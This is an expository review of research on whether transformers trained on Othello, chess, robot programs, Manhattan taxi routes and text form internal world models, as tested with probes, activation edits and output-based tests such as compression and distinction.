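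The weights, the activations and the game were the same in both studies, and only the researchers' labels changed. Nanda and colleagues warn against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network. Black and white are natural categories for someone looking at a board, but a network that predicts both players' moves has to apply the same rule on every turn, and that rule is simpler in terms of the current player's discs and the opponent's. A failed linear probe therefore shows only that the network has no linear code for the property *as labelled*. Some cases may not have a single correct label. Nanda and colleagues imagine a network that computes gravity and contains a neuron whose value is the square of a distance. One could call this a nonlinear code for distance or a linear code for distance squared.

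The network probably combines its representation of the board with other methods to predict moves, and how much it relies on the board may depend on the stage of the game. From about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board did. When few empty squares are left, most of them are legal moves, so simpler cues may be enough. Editing the board representation still changed the predictions in these late positions, with an average of 0.11 errors afterwards.

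### One board from many local rules

A probe can decode the board position without showing how the network computes it. Othello-GPT has eight layers, so it cannot make 60 updates in sequence, one after each move, as a person would. Researchers who analyzed it in 2024 concluded that it most likely uses many separate rules, each for a small part of the board.

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) uses decision trees to look for more such rules. For example, one neuron implements the rule that if A4 was just played and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 should move towards "theirs". The rule does not apply to the same shape elsewhere on the board, and it can be wrong, because B4 or C4 may already belong to the other player. Later layers usually correct these errors. Other neurons detect the patterns of discs that make a particular move legal. Neurons in three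 of the later layers detected 75% of the 1,036 patterns with very few errors. However, switching off one of these neurons typically lowered the probability of its move by only about 1.5 percentage points, and the researchers could not rule out that the network also contains a more compact algorithm.

This account is largely compatible with the claim that Othello-GPT has a world model, though the two are often presented as rivals. The local rules produce the board representation that the probes read and the edits change. They are evidence against the stronger claim that the network has learned the rules of Othello in a general form. The difference matters for unfamiliar data, because a patchwork of local rules is reliable only where training on the games would have corrected its errors.

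Separate probes for each square cannot show whether a model represents "mine" on A4 and "mine" on H7 in related ways. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) treats squares and colours as distinct concepts and finds that the linear directions share structure. The model's representation of the board may therefore be more uniform than the rules that compute it.

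Some experiments test whether the network also represents how the board changes, which a probe for the current state cannot show. Nanda and colleagues found directions in the network's activations for discs that had just flipped, and subtracting one of these directions changed the predicted moves. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) gave the network illegal moves. Linear probes accurately distinguished these from legal moves, and could also distinguish three ways of breaking the rules. Even without labels, the distance the activations moved between turns identified illegal moves better than chance. The network is therefore sensitive to which changes are allowed, but a collection of local rules could also produce this sensitivity.

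Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, tried to avoid probes and their labels. They retrained seven language models, including GPT-2, Llama-2 and Mistral, on Othello. Trained on all the random games, every model predicted an illegal next move less than 0.1% of the time, but the models erred in roughly 3% to 6% of cases when predicting two moves in a row. They then ran the same games through pairs of models and fitted a linear map from the final-layer activations of one to those of the other. The cosine similarity after mapping ranged from 69% to 97%, which Yuan and Søgaard regard as stronger evidence that the models represent the board than the earlier probes gave.

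Comparing models with one another, rather than with the board, seems to give weaker evidence, because two models that predict similar moves could have similar final layers without either representing the board position. The models in this comparison had also trained on only 20,000 games, and between 24% and 38% of their top predictions on random games were illegal. Their activations could therefore be very similar even though they had learned the rules poorly.

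### Programs whose instructions change meaning

Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, designed a control for the possibility that a probe computes its answer from only a record of the input. Their world is an 8-by-8 grid with obstacles, markers and a robot that follows five instructions: move forward, turn left, turn right, pick up a marker and put down a marker. Each training text gave five pairs of grids, before and after running a program, followed by the program. The text never included the states in between.

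Jin and Rinard trained a transformer with 350 million weights on 500,000 programs that control a robot. It then wrote a correct program for 92.4% of new specifications. They recorded its activations as it wrote and trained probes to predict from them the robot's position and direction after each instruction, and whether an obstacle would block it. Over the second half of training, the probes' accuracy rose together with the model's ability to write correct programs.

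For the control, Jin and Rinard kept the programs and activations but changed what the instructions meant. In one version they swapped only left and right, and in the other they gave all five instructions new meanings. For example, the program "move, turn right, move" takes a robot facing north on an open grid one square north and one square east. If "turn right" now means "turn left", the robot ends up one square north and one square west. They trained new probes to read these altered states from the original activations. If the activations held only a list of instructions, a probe should learn to read the original and altered states equally well.

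| Probe | Original meanings | Left and right swapped | All five changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| One-layer nonlinear | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Two-layer nonlinear | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

The original meanings were easier to read in every case, which supports the view that the model had computed something about the robot. But the gaps are modest, especially for the strongest probe, which could compute much of the altered meaning itself. The gaps are also hard to interpret as a measure of the model's contribution. On an open grid, swapping left and right mirrors the robot's path, so a probe might get the altered state by reflecting the true one. The gaps in the last column may be larger because four of the five instructions now turn the robot, compared with two originally, which could make its direction harder to track.

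The swap lowered the accuracy of linear probes, which give the cleanest comparison, by 5.9 percentage points. Unlike the edits to Othello-GPT, Jin and Rinard's control changed the labels rather than the activations, so it does not test whether the model uses the robot's position to choose the next instruction.

### Searching for sequences that break the model

Sequence tests by Vafa and colleagues, on Othello models and other models, had already suggested that a model can be highly accurate on ordinary games and still have gaps in its world model. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, looked for such gaps in 24 chess models. They call a model sound if its preferred next move is legal after every legal sequence of moves, so a single counterexample shows that a model is unsound.

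A program searched for counterexamples by playing white against the model. It always played the legal move after which the model gave the highest probability to some illegal reply. If one move left the most likely illegal reply at 2% and another left it at 30%, the program played the second. No model was sound. One that had learned from ten million random games made an illegal move in 97% of games against this opponent, compared with 67% when white moved at random and 17% when white played the legal moves that the model considered most likely. Yet the models with the most training data chose legal moves more than 99.7% of the time in ordinary test games.

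A model trained on 16 million human games did much better against the same opponent when games began with openings from its training data, making illegal moves in fewer than 40% of them. When games began with 60 random legal moves, the figure rose to 86%. The model seems to have been reliable in the first test mostly because its own moves led to positions similar to those in its training data. Whether this model appears to know the rules therefore depends on the test data.

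Balogh and Jelasity also doubt that the models use the board that probes can read. Choosing white's moves to confuse a board probe was usually less effective at making a model predict an illegal move than choosing them at random. When this attack did produce an illegal move from a model with a large training set, the move was also illegal on the probe's board in at least 80% of cases. In those cases, the model's activations contained the information needed to avoid the error, but its prediction did not match that information.

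This does not overturn the results from Othello, because the chess probes used only the last layer, where a model may have finished using the board, whereas the successful edits to Othello-GPT began in the middle layers. It does show that being able to decode the board from a model's activations guarantees little about the model's behaviour. Soundness is also a very strict standard, since a model can represent the board correctly in nearly all positions and still fail against an opponent that searches for the exceptions.

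### Shuffled data and predictions made in advance

A model might seem to represent the state of its world when it has only learned which items tend to occur together. In 2026 one researcher tested for this with small transformers trained on seven kinds of sequence: Othello games, music by Bach, routes through city streets, aircraft flights, chains of permutations, mazes and web-server logs. The controls were networks trained on shuffled data. Shuffling within each sequence destroys the order but preserves which items occur together, while shuffling across the whole corpus destroys both.

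For flights, the researcher replaced the activations at one point with those from another flight and measured how far the predictions shifted to match the other aircraft's phase, such as climbing or descending. The effect was 0.47 with real data, 0.31 with data shuffled within each flight and zero with fully shuffled data, so about two thirds of it remained without order information. For city routes, a probe could read a location far better from trained networks than from untrained ones, but most of the effect of swapping activations was already present in the input vectors, before any layer had processed the route. This looks more like a record of which streets occur together than a map that the network computes, and it fails the condition that a world model be learned and not merely present in the input.

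The researcher also proposed that a network represents a feature only if it needs the feature to predict the next token, and published predictions for the mazes and the web logs before training those models. To predict the next step in a maze, a network needs the current cell and the goal but not the starting cell. The researcher therefore predicted that a probe would read the starting cell at most 10 percentage points better from the trained network than from an untrained one, but the difference was 15 points. The researcher then revised the hypothesis to allow for attention copying parts of the input forward whether or not they are useful. For the logs, the revised hypothesis correctly predicted that a probe could read the size category of a session's first request. It also predicted that a probe could not read a running count of large responses, which was wrong by a wide margin, even after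 a correction for position in the session.

These are small experiments by one person, but they expose a gap in the theoretical argument. A network must keep certain distinctions to predict well, but it can also keep others that it doesn't need. A probe can therefore find a feature that is unnecessary for prediction and that may be absent from a network with a different architecture or training set.

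### How far toy worlds resemble language

The Othello results are a clear counterexample to the claim that training on next-token prediction can produce only surface statistics, because researchers can read the model's internal board and edit it, even into an impossible position. The results don't establish how often language models form similar representations, and there are reasons to expect a less clear answer there.

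The moves in an Othello game determine the board exactly, while a text usually leaves most of the world it describes unstated. Training on random legal games also rewards a network for tracking every square. Human text is probably more like the championship games, where some situations occur constantly and others almost never, and where the network's representation of the board was less accurate. Othello-GPT could also use all its weights for one simple game, which left room for thousands of separate rules. A language model has to fit far more into limited space, which might push it towards more general solutions or cruder approximations.

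Othello-GPT also learned only one set of rules, while text comes from many sources that contradict one another. *MetaOthello* (2026) sets up a middle case with a family of games that share a board and move tokens but differ in their starting positions, legal moves or rules for updating the board. The same list of moves can lead to different boards in different games, so a network trained on several games may have to identify the game before it can represent the position.

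Failures in toy worlds may not carry over either. The chess models had only 86 million weights, and they reliably became harder to make fail as their training data grew. But even a model trained on the largest set of human games still failed on unfamiliar openings, which suggests that more data of the same kind may make a gap harder to find without closing it.

The choice of labels probably matters even more for language models. An Othello square has only three possible states, so researchers could try another way of describing them and check the result against the rules. The world that text describes has no comparable list of states. A language model could represent some part of that world linearly, and probes would miss it if nobody had thought of the right categories.

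## A model trained on taxi routes through Manhattan

On a street map, as in a board game, the moves so far determine the true position, so researchers know where the model should be. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers on routes through Manhattan and concluded from the models' output that none had recovered the street map. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the activations of one of these models and found a nearly complete map. The weights were the same, so the disagreement comes from how the two studies tested them.

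### Three sets of routes

Vafa and colleagues turned Manhattan into a graph of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, each running one way between two intersections. Every street has one of eight compass directions. The typical intersection has two legal exits, and no intersection has two exits in the same direction. A training route lists the origin and destination, then directions such as "N" or "SE", then an end token. The models never received coordinates or a list of streets, so they could locate the taxi only by working out where the directions led.

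The three training sets differed in how the taxi chose its way:

- *Shortest paths* gave the shortest route between the pickup and drop-off points of real taxi rides from 2014 (2.9 million routes).
- *Noisy shortest paths* did the same after adding random delays to the streets, as traffic would (31 million routes).
- *Random walks* started at a random intersection and took random legal exits for up to 100 steps (91 million routes).

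A transformer with 89 million weights was trained on the shortest paths, and two with 1.5 billion weights each were trained on the other sets. All three did well by ordinary measures. For new origin-destination pairs, between 96% and 99% of their routes were legal, and the model trained on shortest paths found the true shortest route 97% of the time.

### Why legal next moves prove little

The street network is a deterministic finite automaton, a machine with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. Each state combines the taxi's current intersection with its destination, so there are about 21 million states. Vafa and colleagues say that a model recovers the automaton if, after any legal sequence, it allows exactly the continuations that the automaton allows. They prove that a model does this if and only if it is right about every possible next token. But a model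 that is nearly always right about the next token can still be very far from recovering the automaton.

Their example is a simplified version of Connect-4. Players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full, and a move is legal if its column has room. A program that gives each column a probability of 1/7 on every turn has no information about the board, but if the columns hold 1,000 discs each, its moves are legal in more than 99% of positions.

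Checking sequences of several moves exposes the program's flaw. Suppose two boards have the same legal next moves, but column 3 has room for two more discs on one and three on the other. The sequence 3, 3, 3 is legal only on the second board. The Myhill-Nerode theorem guarantees that, for any two states of an automaton with no redundant states, some sequence is legal from only one of them. Such a sequence may be hard to find by chance. For one pair of Connect-4 boards, the shortest one has four moves, while about 8.8 × 10²⁷ sequences of 29 moves are legal on both.

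### The compression and distinction tests

Vafa and colleagues built two tests on this theorem. The *compression* test compares two routes that take different streets to the same intersection and are headed for the same destination. Since the state is the same, any continuation that is legal after one route is legal after the other. They sampled 30 continuations from the model after one route and checked whether the model gave every token in them a probability above 1% after the other. The pair failed if any token did not meet this threshold.

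The *distinction* test takes routes that lead to different states and looks at which continuations separate those states, meaning they are valid from one state but not the other. Recall is the share of continuations separating the states in the real city that also separate them according to the model, and precision is the share of those separating them according to the model that also do so in the real city.

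| Training routes | Legal next move | Position probe | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

By the two older measures, all three models appear to have learned the street map. Their top predicted next move was almost always legal, and a linear probe on the last layer usually identified the taxi's current intersection. The models differed on the new tests. The one trained on random walks distinguished different states almost perfectly, but half the time it treated two routes to the same state as if they led to different ones. Its compression score was 1.00 when the researchers checked continuations of only one move, which shows the same weakness of next-move tests as the Connect-4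 example.

The compression test is very strict. If each move independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of falling below the threshold, a pair tested on 30 continuations of 60 moves would pass only about one time in six. The score also depends on the threshold. Lowering it from 1% to 0.01% raised the random-walk model's compression score from 0.50 to 0.79, and distinction recall was still 0.97. At 0.0001%, compression reached 0.99, but recall fell to 0.11 because the model now allowed almost every move. No threshold made the model perfect on both tests, but some reasonable thresholds make it look better than the 1% threshold does.

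### Impossible streets and detours

For each model, Vafa and colleagues drew the map implied by 6,400 routes it generated. Their algorithm kept the intersections in their true places and drew a real street for every legal move. When a model made an illegal move, the algorithm added a new street in that direction to a nearby intersection, choosing the intersection from which the route could continue legally for longest. The random-walk model's map had streets labelled northwest that ran east, and others that would have needed flyovers.

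A few random errors might produce such a map even if the model represented the streets correctly. To test this, the researchers took true routes and changed a direction at random in as many of them as the model had got wrong. The map built from these routes was much closer to the real one, which suggests that the model's errors were not just random mistakes in writing out directions.

In the detour test, the researchers replaced some of the model's moves with other legal moves that kept the destination within reach. When they chose these detours at random, the share of valid routes from the shortest-path model fell from 99% to 69% with detours on 1% of steps, and to 8% with detours on 10%. The random-walk model did much better, producing valid routes 97% of the time with detours on half of all steps and 74% of the time with detours on three quarters of them. When the researchers instead chose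 the legal move that the model considered least likely, still on three quarters of steps, its share of valid routes fell to 51%.

Vafa and colleagues found a similar contrast in Othello when they applied their tests to two versions of Othello-GPT, one trained on random games and the other on championship games. They describe the versions as similar by the older measures, though the similarity is only rough, since probes had read the board less accurately from the championship version. The random-game version scored 0.98 on compression, and the championship version scored 0.00. When random legal moves replaced 10% of the models' own, the random-game version still played legally to the end in 97% of games, compared with only 5% for the championship version.

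The study also tested language models on puzzles about seating three people. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single answer, but its compression score was 0.21, and the best of the eight models scored 0.53. When two sets of clues allowed the same seatings, the models often accepted a further clue after one set and rejected it after the other. The scores are based on written answers, so an error in reasoning can lower them just as a missing representation would.

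*Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn't have a coherent understanding* (MIT, 2024) described the result to the public as navigation "without having formed an accurate internal map of the city". That claim is about the model's internals, but all of the new tests examined its outputs. The probe was the only measure of the internals, and it had read the position correctly 99% of the time in the random-walk model.

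### A map inside the random-walk model

Beckmann and colleagues took that model and used the difference-of-means method to find a direction for each intersection. They located the taxi on a new ride by finding the intersection whose average activation was nearest to the current activation. At layer 18 of 48, this was at least 90% accurate for 99.6% of intersections.

They then tested whether the model uses these directions, with an edit they call teleportation. Suppose the taxi is at intersection X, one block south of its destination, and should go north. Another intersection, T, is one block west of the destination, so a taxi there should go east. The edit changes the activation vector **h** at layer 11 to

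**h** + 1.5**u**_T − 1.5**u**_X,

where **u**_T and **u**_X are the directions for the two intersections. If the model relies on this code, it should now choose east, although the taxi's recorded moves still lead to X. In 200 test cases the edit produced the predicted move 93% of the time, compared with 8% when the researchers used the directions of random intersections and never without an edit. Across all 4,202 intersections that they could test, it worked in most cases for 94%.

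A map records how intersections connect as well as which intersections exist. For each of the eight compass directions, the researchers trained a linear probe on the activations during a ride to predict the code of the intersection that a move in that direction would reach. They held out a quarter of the starting intersections so that a probe could not rely on memorising where each street led. The probes identified the right next intersection for 89.2% of legal moves from the held-out intersections, including moves that the taxi did not make, compared with 0.03% when the targets were shuffled.

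The model can also produce these connections itself. The researchers inserted the code for an intersection into an otherwise averaged context, gave the model a move, and measured which intersection's code grew most. For 76.6% of streets, it was the code for the correct next intersection, out of more than 4,500 candidate intersections.

The codes also contain geographic information. A linear map from an intersection's direction to its latitude and longitude reached an *R*² of 0.988 on held-out intersections. However, the same procedure reached about 0.5 on an untrained network, so some of this information may come from the input. Beckmann and colleagues also did not show that the model uses it.

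The model also has what the researchers call a goal compass, a plane in activation space in which the angle gives the direction from the taxi to its destination. When they set the compass to a chosen direction, the taxi headed that way for the next 12 moves, with a median error of 18°. When they removed the compass, more than 99% of moves stayed legal, but on the longest trips the share of taxis that reached the destination fell from 94% to 23%. The street map and the compass are therefore partly separate, and a test of the finished route depends on both.

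### How a taxi with a good map leaves the road

The reconstructed map came from routes between random pairs of intersections. These trips are longer than ordinary training routes, with a median shortest path of 32 moves compared with 9. Because the model learned from random walks, its routes also wander, and the taxi can still be far from its destination after 60 moves. States at least 60 moves into a ride with at least 20 still to go make up 0.1% of the states in ordinary rides and 5.4% of those in the longer ones. More than half of the rides that left the street network left it from such a state.

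Beckmann and colleagues call this the stress test. The model made an illegal move on 8.5% of the test's rides, and they traced most of these moves to overlapping codes combined with a weak position signal.

The overlap comes from superposition. The model has to distinguish more than 4,500 intersections, but 90% of the variation among their directions lies in 244 dimensions. The angle between an intersection's direction and the nearest other intersection's direction averages 48° (a cosine similarity of 0.67). When the model activates the direction for the true intersection, it therefore partly activates the directions for others.

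The true intersection usually scores well above the others. If its code has a strength of 500, an intersection with a similarity of 0.67 scores 0.67 × 500 = 335, and interference would have to add another 165 for the wrong intersection to score highest. If the true signal weakens to 240, the wrong intersection scores 161, and interference of only 80 is enough. On long rides, the signal drops sharply when the taxi has made many moves and is still far from its destination, and the interference grows with the number of moves.

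A mistake of this kind is often harmless. The model tends to represent intersections that have the same legal exits with similar directions, which the researchers call affordance packing. If the taxi can go north or east both from its true position and from where the model places it, the next move will still be legal. The model also draws on its recent estimates of the taxi's position, so it can recover. In an experiment on rides of about 30 moves, the current intersection could be read from the model with 99.8% accuracy. Erasing all earlier position codes reduced the accuracy to 14.8%, while keeping only the last six restored it to 91.7%.

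The model makes illegal moves when the signal weakens further and it confuses the true intersection with one that has different exits. A move that would be legal there then takes the taxi off the street network. In about a quarter of the illegal moves, the strongest code belonged to a wrong intersection whose direction overlapped with that of the true one. In another quarter, the true code was still strongest, but wrong codes active alongside it raised the probability of illegal moves. In 29%, the true signal was so weak that the strongest code had almost nothing in common with it. In a further 16%, a signal to give up and stop was active and the interference was unusually strong.

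To test this explanation, the researchers weakened the true signal and added noise on rides that had been going well, which made the model produce illegal moves. They also removed the interference from rides that had failed, which reduced the probability of an illegal move by between 63% and 90%, depending on the type of failure. Random edits of the same size had much less effect.

The same explanation covers much of the detour and compression results. A single forced move weakened the position signal no more than an ordinary move did, but repeated detours kept the taxi far from its destination until late in the ride. For the compression test, the researchers examined 146 pairs of routes and could read the correct shared intersection after both routes in every pair, including the 94 that failed the test. The model represented both routes as reaching the same place, and the disagreement arose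 later, during the long continuations.

To check this, they took 60 pairs of 12-move routes and changed only the destination. The compression score was 0.98 when the destination was one to four moves away and 0.17 when it was more than 60 moves away, though the shared intersection was still readable after nearly every route. The score therefore measured how difficult the rest of the trip was at least as much as whether the model recognised the state.

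### What the outputs and the activations each establish

The most direct test of the two accounts is to give the model a clearer signal of the taxi's position. If the model's map were wrong, this should not help it choose legal moves. Beckmann and colleagues added the direction for the taxi's true intersection at layer 11 after every move. The share of stress-test rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, so about two thirds of the failures disappeared.

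Results on the other two tests improved less. Success with hostile detours rose from 63.1% to 71.9% and compression from 0.52 to 0.69, so most of the shortfall remained in both. This may be partly because the edit strengthens the true signal without removing the interference. About a tenth of the detour rides also ended with the taxi stopping in the wrong place, a failure unrelated to the streets. Losing track of the position is therefore a good explanation for most illegal moves in the stress test, but it only partly explains the failures in the other two. Because the researchers supplied the true position, the edit shows that the later layers can use a clear signal, but not that the model could have produced one on its own.

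Vafa and colleagues define recovery of the street network in terms of a model's outputs, and they were right that this model fails by that standard. Their tests also predicted a practical weakness that next-move accuracy had missed, and they work on models whose weights are secret because they do not require access to activations. But the results do not show that the internal map is incoherent, because the model could have a good map and still lose track of its position. The comparison with randomly corrupted routes could not rule this out. A model that lost its place would make moves that fit a different intersection, mostly on long trips, whereas the errors in the corrupted routes were scattered at random.

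A high compression score doesn't prove that a model has a good map either, because the model can give two routes the same wrong continuations. Beckmann and colleagues followed a smaller model through training, and at an early stage it scored 0.40 even though only 1.8% of its stress-test rides stayed on the streets.

Looking at activations also has limits. The researchers knew the true street network and used it to label every visit, which nobody could do for most of what a language model learns about. They say the model meets the philosophical conditions of structural correspondence and exploitation, but the teleportation edit tests whether the model uses individual intersection codes, not whether it uses the distances between them. It would be useful to combine the two approaches by applying compression and distinction to activations. *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*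 (2025) does this for a simpler kind of task by measuring how much the sets of active neurons overlap after two prompts. The overlap should be large if the prompts lead to the same state and small otherwise.

The evidence is mixed on whether this model's map depends on the data used to examine it. The directions came from ordinary rides but still identified the taxi's position 99% of the time in the stress test, so their meaning carried over to unfamiliar trips. However, replacing a nearby destination with a distant one weakened the signal in 87% of cases, even though the taxi had not moved. A representation can therefore keep the same meaning across contexts while the model becomes less reliable at using it.

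### The training routes decided whether a map formed

Beckmann and colleagues also applied their methods to the other two Manhattan models and to two smaller models that other researchers had trained on the random walks.

| Model | Intersections read with at least 90% accuracy | Next intersection found | Stress-test rides without illegal moves | Hostile detours completed | Compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
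| Shortest paths | 12.7% | 23.5% | 71.7% | 0.0% | 0.10 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 17.1% | 12.2% | 74.7% | 0.2% | 0.05 |
| Random walks, large | 99.6% | 89.2% | 91.5% | 63.1% | 0.52 |
| Random walks, small | 99.7% | 81.9% | 96.7% | 77.5% | 0.52 |
| Random walks, small, next-latent | 99.9% | 94.8% | 97.3% | 78.5% | 0.56 |

For the two models trained on sensible routes, the internal evidence supports the conclusion of Vafa and colleagues. Neither the amount of data nor model size can fully explain the difference. The model trained on noisy shortest paths had 1.5 billion weights, as many as the large random-walk model, and processed more tokens in training (about 8.4 billion compared with 4.7 billion) because it went through its data five times.

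A more likely reason is that different routes require a model to predict different things. On a random walk every legal exit is possible, so to predict well a model has to spread its probability over all the legal exits and nothing else. On a shortest path only one exit is usually right, and a model can often guess it from the direction of the destination. Both models trained on sensible routes had a working goal compass, with steering errors of 23° and 26°, but they had not learned the streets in a reliable form.

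A model can score low here and still hold information about position. The probe that Vafa and colleagues fitted to the shortest-path model had been right 91% of the time. Part of the gap arises because the table counts only intersections that pass a 90% threshold. The extraction method also matters. In a separate comparison on the shortest-path model, a trained probe read the position correctly 92.3% of the time, and the difference-of-means directions only 53.9%. But the difference-of-means directions worked better for teleportation, succeeding 35.5% of the time compared with 20.5% for the probe. The method that reads a property most accurately may not find the direction that the model uses most.

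A smaller experiment supports the importance of exploration. In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on walks around 4-by-4 grids. The squares had new random names each time, so the model had to build a map from each walk instead of storing one in its weights. A model trained to predict random walks developed a grid of coordinates in its middle layers. When the researchers erased its record of past directions from layer 8 onwards, it still completed loops perfectly. Models trained to output shortest paths depended on that record in every layer.

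One of these models first learned from walks that visited every square once, then received random walks as context while it continued to output shortest paths. It improved on unfamiliar grids but still depended on past directions. The prediction task may therefore matter more than the input. However, the shortest-path models were never trained to predict the walks themselves, so this experiment changed the task along with the data.

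### Training a model to predict its own next state

If prediction alone does not always produce a reliable map, a different training objective might. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, start from a problem that also came up in the theory of belief states: a transformer can look back at the whole sequence, so nothing forces it to summarise the past at each position. They add a small network *f* that has to predict the transformer's next final-layer state from the current one and the next token,

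**ĥ**ₜ₊₁ = *f*(**h**ₜ, *x*ₜ₊₁).

Training then reduces both the usual token-prediction error and the distance between **ĥ**ₜ₊₁ and the actual **h**ₜ₊₁. (A further term makes the predicted state give the same token forecast as the actual one.) After training, the small network is no longer needed, and the transformer runs as before.

Teoh and colleagues prove that if both main predictions are perfect, **h**ₜ contains everything from the past that is relevant to the future. The transformer can predict the next token from **h**ₜ. Given that token, *f* computes the next state, from which the transformer can predict the following token, and so on to the end of the sequence. None of these steps uses the earlier tokens directly, so **h**ₜ must already contain any information from them that the predictions require. For the taxi, that information is the current intersection and the destination.

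They trained models with 88 million weights on the random walks, with and without the extra objective. Next-latent training raised compression from 0.65 to 0.71 and the share of valid routes under random detours from 85% to 95%. The effective number of dimensions in the final layer fell from 160 to 53. Training a model to predict several tokens ahead gave the same detour score as next-latent training and nearly the same number of dimensions, but did not improve compression.

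These scores are not comparable with the original ones, because Teoh and colleagues trained for six passes through the data instead of one and tested only trips of up to 50 moves. On the common tests in the table above, the small model with ordinary training already showed most of the next-latent model's improvement over the large random-walk model. Longer training probably explains part of this. The small models also confused intersections less often. The strongest code was wrong at 1.5% of steps in the large model, 0.6% in the small one and 0.2% in the one with next-latent training. The small models' codes for the intersections were about as readable as the large model's, so they seem to be better at tracking the taxi but not at mapping the city.

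Next-latent training made the clearest difference to the streets. Probes found the next intersection for 94.8% of moves, compared with 81.9% after ordinary training. But the next-latent model did worse in the intervention on streets. When the researchers inserted an intersection's code and gave the model a move, the correct next intersection was among the five codes that grew most for only 17.5% of streets, compared with 39.7% in the small model with ordinary training and 93.5% in the large one. Beckmann and colleagues suspect that the test is unfair to the small models because it supplies a single past position, while the model would normally draw on many. They therefore treat success as good evidence that a model encodes the streets, but do not treat failure as evidence that it doesn't. That is reasonable, but it means that the evidence for the next-latent model's street map comes mainly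 from probes, and there is less evidence that the model uses the map.

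## Reading places and dates from language models

The moves in a game or a taxi ride determine the true state of a small world. Nobody can list the true states of the world that ordinary text describes, but parts of it have known values, such as a city's latitude and longitude or the year a historical figure died. Researchers can therefore test whether a language model's activations contain these values, even though the model learned only to predict text.

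### Maps and timelines in Llama-2

Gurnee and Tegmark compiled six datasets. Three contain 39,585 places around the world, 29,997 in the United States and 19,838 in New York City. The other three contain 37,539 historical figures with their years of death, 31,321 songs, films and books with their release dates, and 28,389 *New York Times* headlines with their publication dates. They fitted the ridge-regression probes described earlier to each dataset, layer by layer.

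The scores rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Larger models did better, as these *R*² values on held-out items show, taken about 60% of the way through each model:

| Dataset | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B | Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| US places | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| New York City places | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Historical figures | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
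| Songs, films and books | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Headlines | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.75 |

Gurnee and Tegmark expected the low scores for New York because most of the places there are obscure. Pythia models, which were trained on 300 billion tokens, scored well below Llama-2, which was trained on two trillion. Nonlinear probes did little better than linear ones. Asking for the coordinates in the prompt made almost no difference, but putting ten random tokens in front of a name lowered the scores.

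### Held-out countries and single neurons

Gurnee and Tegmark tested whether the probes were just assembling a map from separate country features by leaving one country out of training at a time, or one century for historical figures. They measured a place's error as the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true position than its own prediction was. Guessing would give an error of 0.5. For Llama-2-70B, the error rose from 0.07 to 0.16 when a place's country was left out. For New York, leaving out a borough raised it from 0.26 to 0.43, which is not far from guessing. Leaving out a century hardly mattered (0.115 compared with 0.119).

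The probes generally put a country left out of their training data in the right direction from the average training location, but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark consider this weak evidence that the model has its own coordinates, which a probe must learn to convert into latitude and longitude. They add that the model could instead have features that indicate whether a place is in a particular region, where the regions don't follow national borders.

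The researchers also looked for individual neurons whose weights pointed in nearly the same direction as a probe. Some of these neurons tracked location or date fairly well, although no one had trained them to do so. One neuron in Llama-2-7B had a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. When the researchers fixed its activation at different values while the model completed a sentence saying that a work "was written in 19", the predicted decade changed. Switching off a neuron that tracked location hurt predictions most in sentences such as one calling Mount Etna among the tallest active volcanoes in Europe. This is evidence that the model uses these neurons, but it needs to know only the continent, not the exact location, to finish the sentence about Etna.

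Gurnee and Tegmark asked whether language models learn "superficial statistics" or "coherent and grounded representations that reflect the real world", and they report evidence for the second. Their results suggest that modern language models "possess basic ingredients of a world model". They only conjecture that these ingredients belong to a larger causal model used for prediction.

Critics replied that a probe finds only correlations. Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, therefore edited the activations of two smaller models, DeBERTa and GPT-Neo. The models' predictions of a city's country improved when the edits made a probe's reading of the city's location more accurate, and got worse when the edits made it less accurate. But the experiment cannot distinguish a map from a set of features that record only which country each city is in, because either could support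 these predictions.

### How much a probe can learn by itself

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much the probe itself contributes to its accuracy. They trained probes on ELMo, an earlier language model, to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might always count as an adverb. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising each word's label. They call the difference in accuracy between the real task and the control task the probe's *selectivity*.

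A linear probe was right 97.2% of the time on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random labels, a selectivity (the difference between the two) of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The hidden layer added almost nothing on the real task but let the probe memorise nearly any labelling. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% compared with 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 compared with 31.4), possibly because it is easier to tell from the first layer which word the model is reading.

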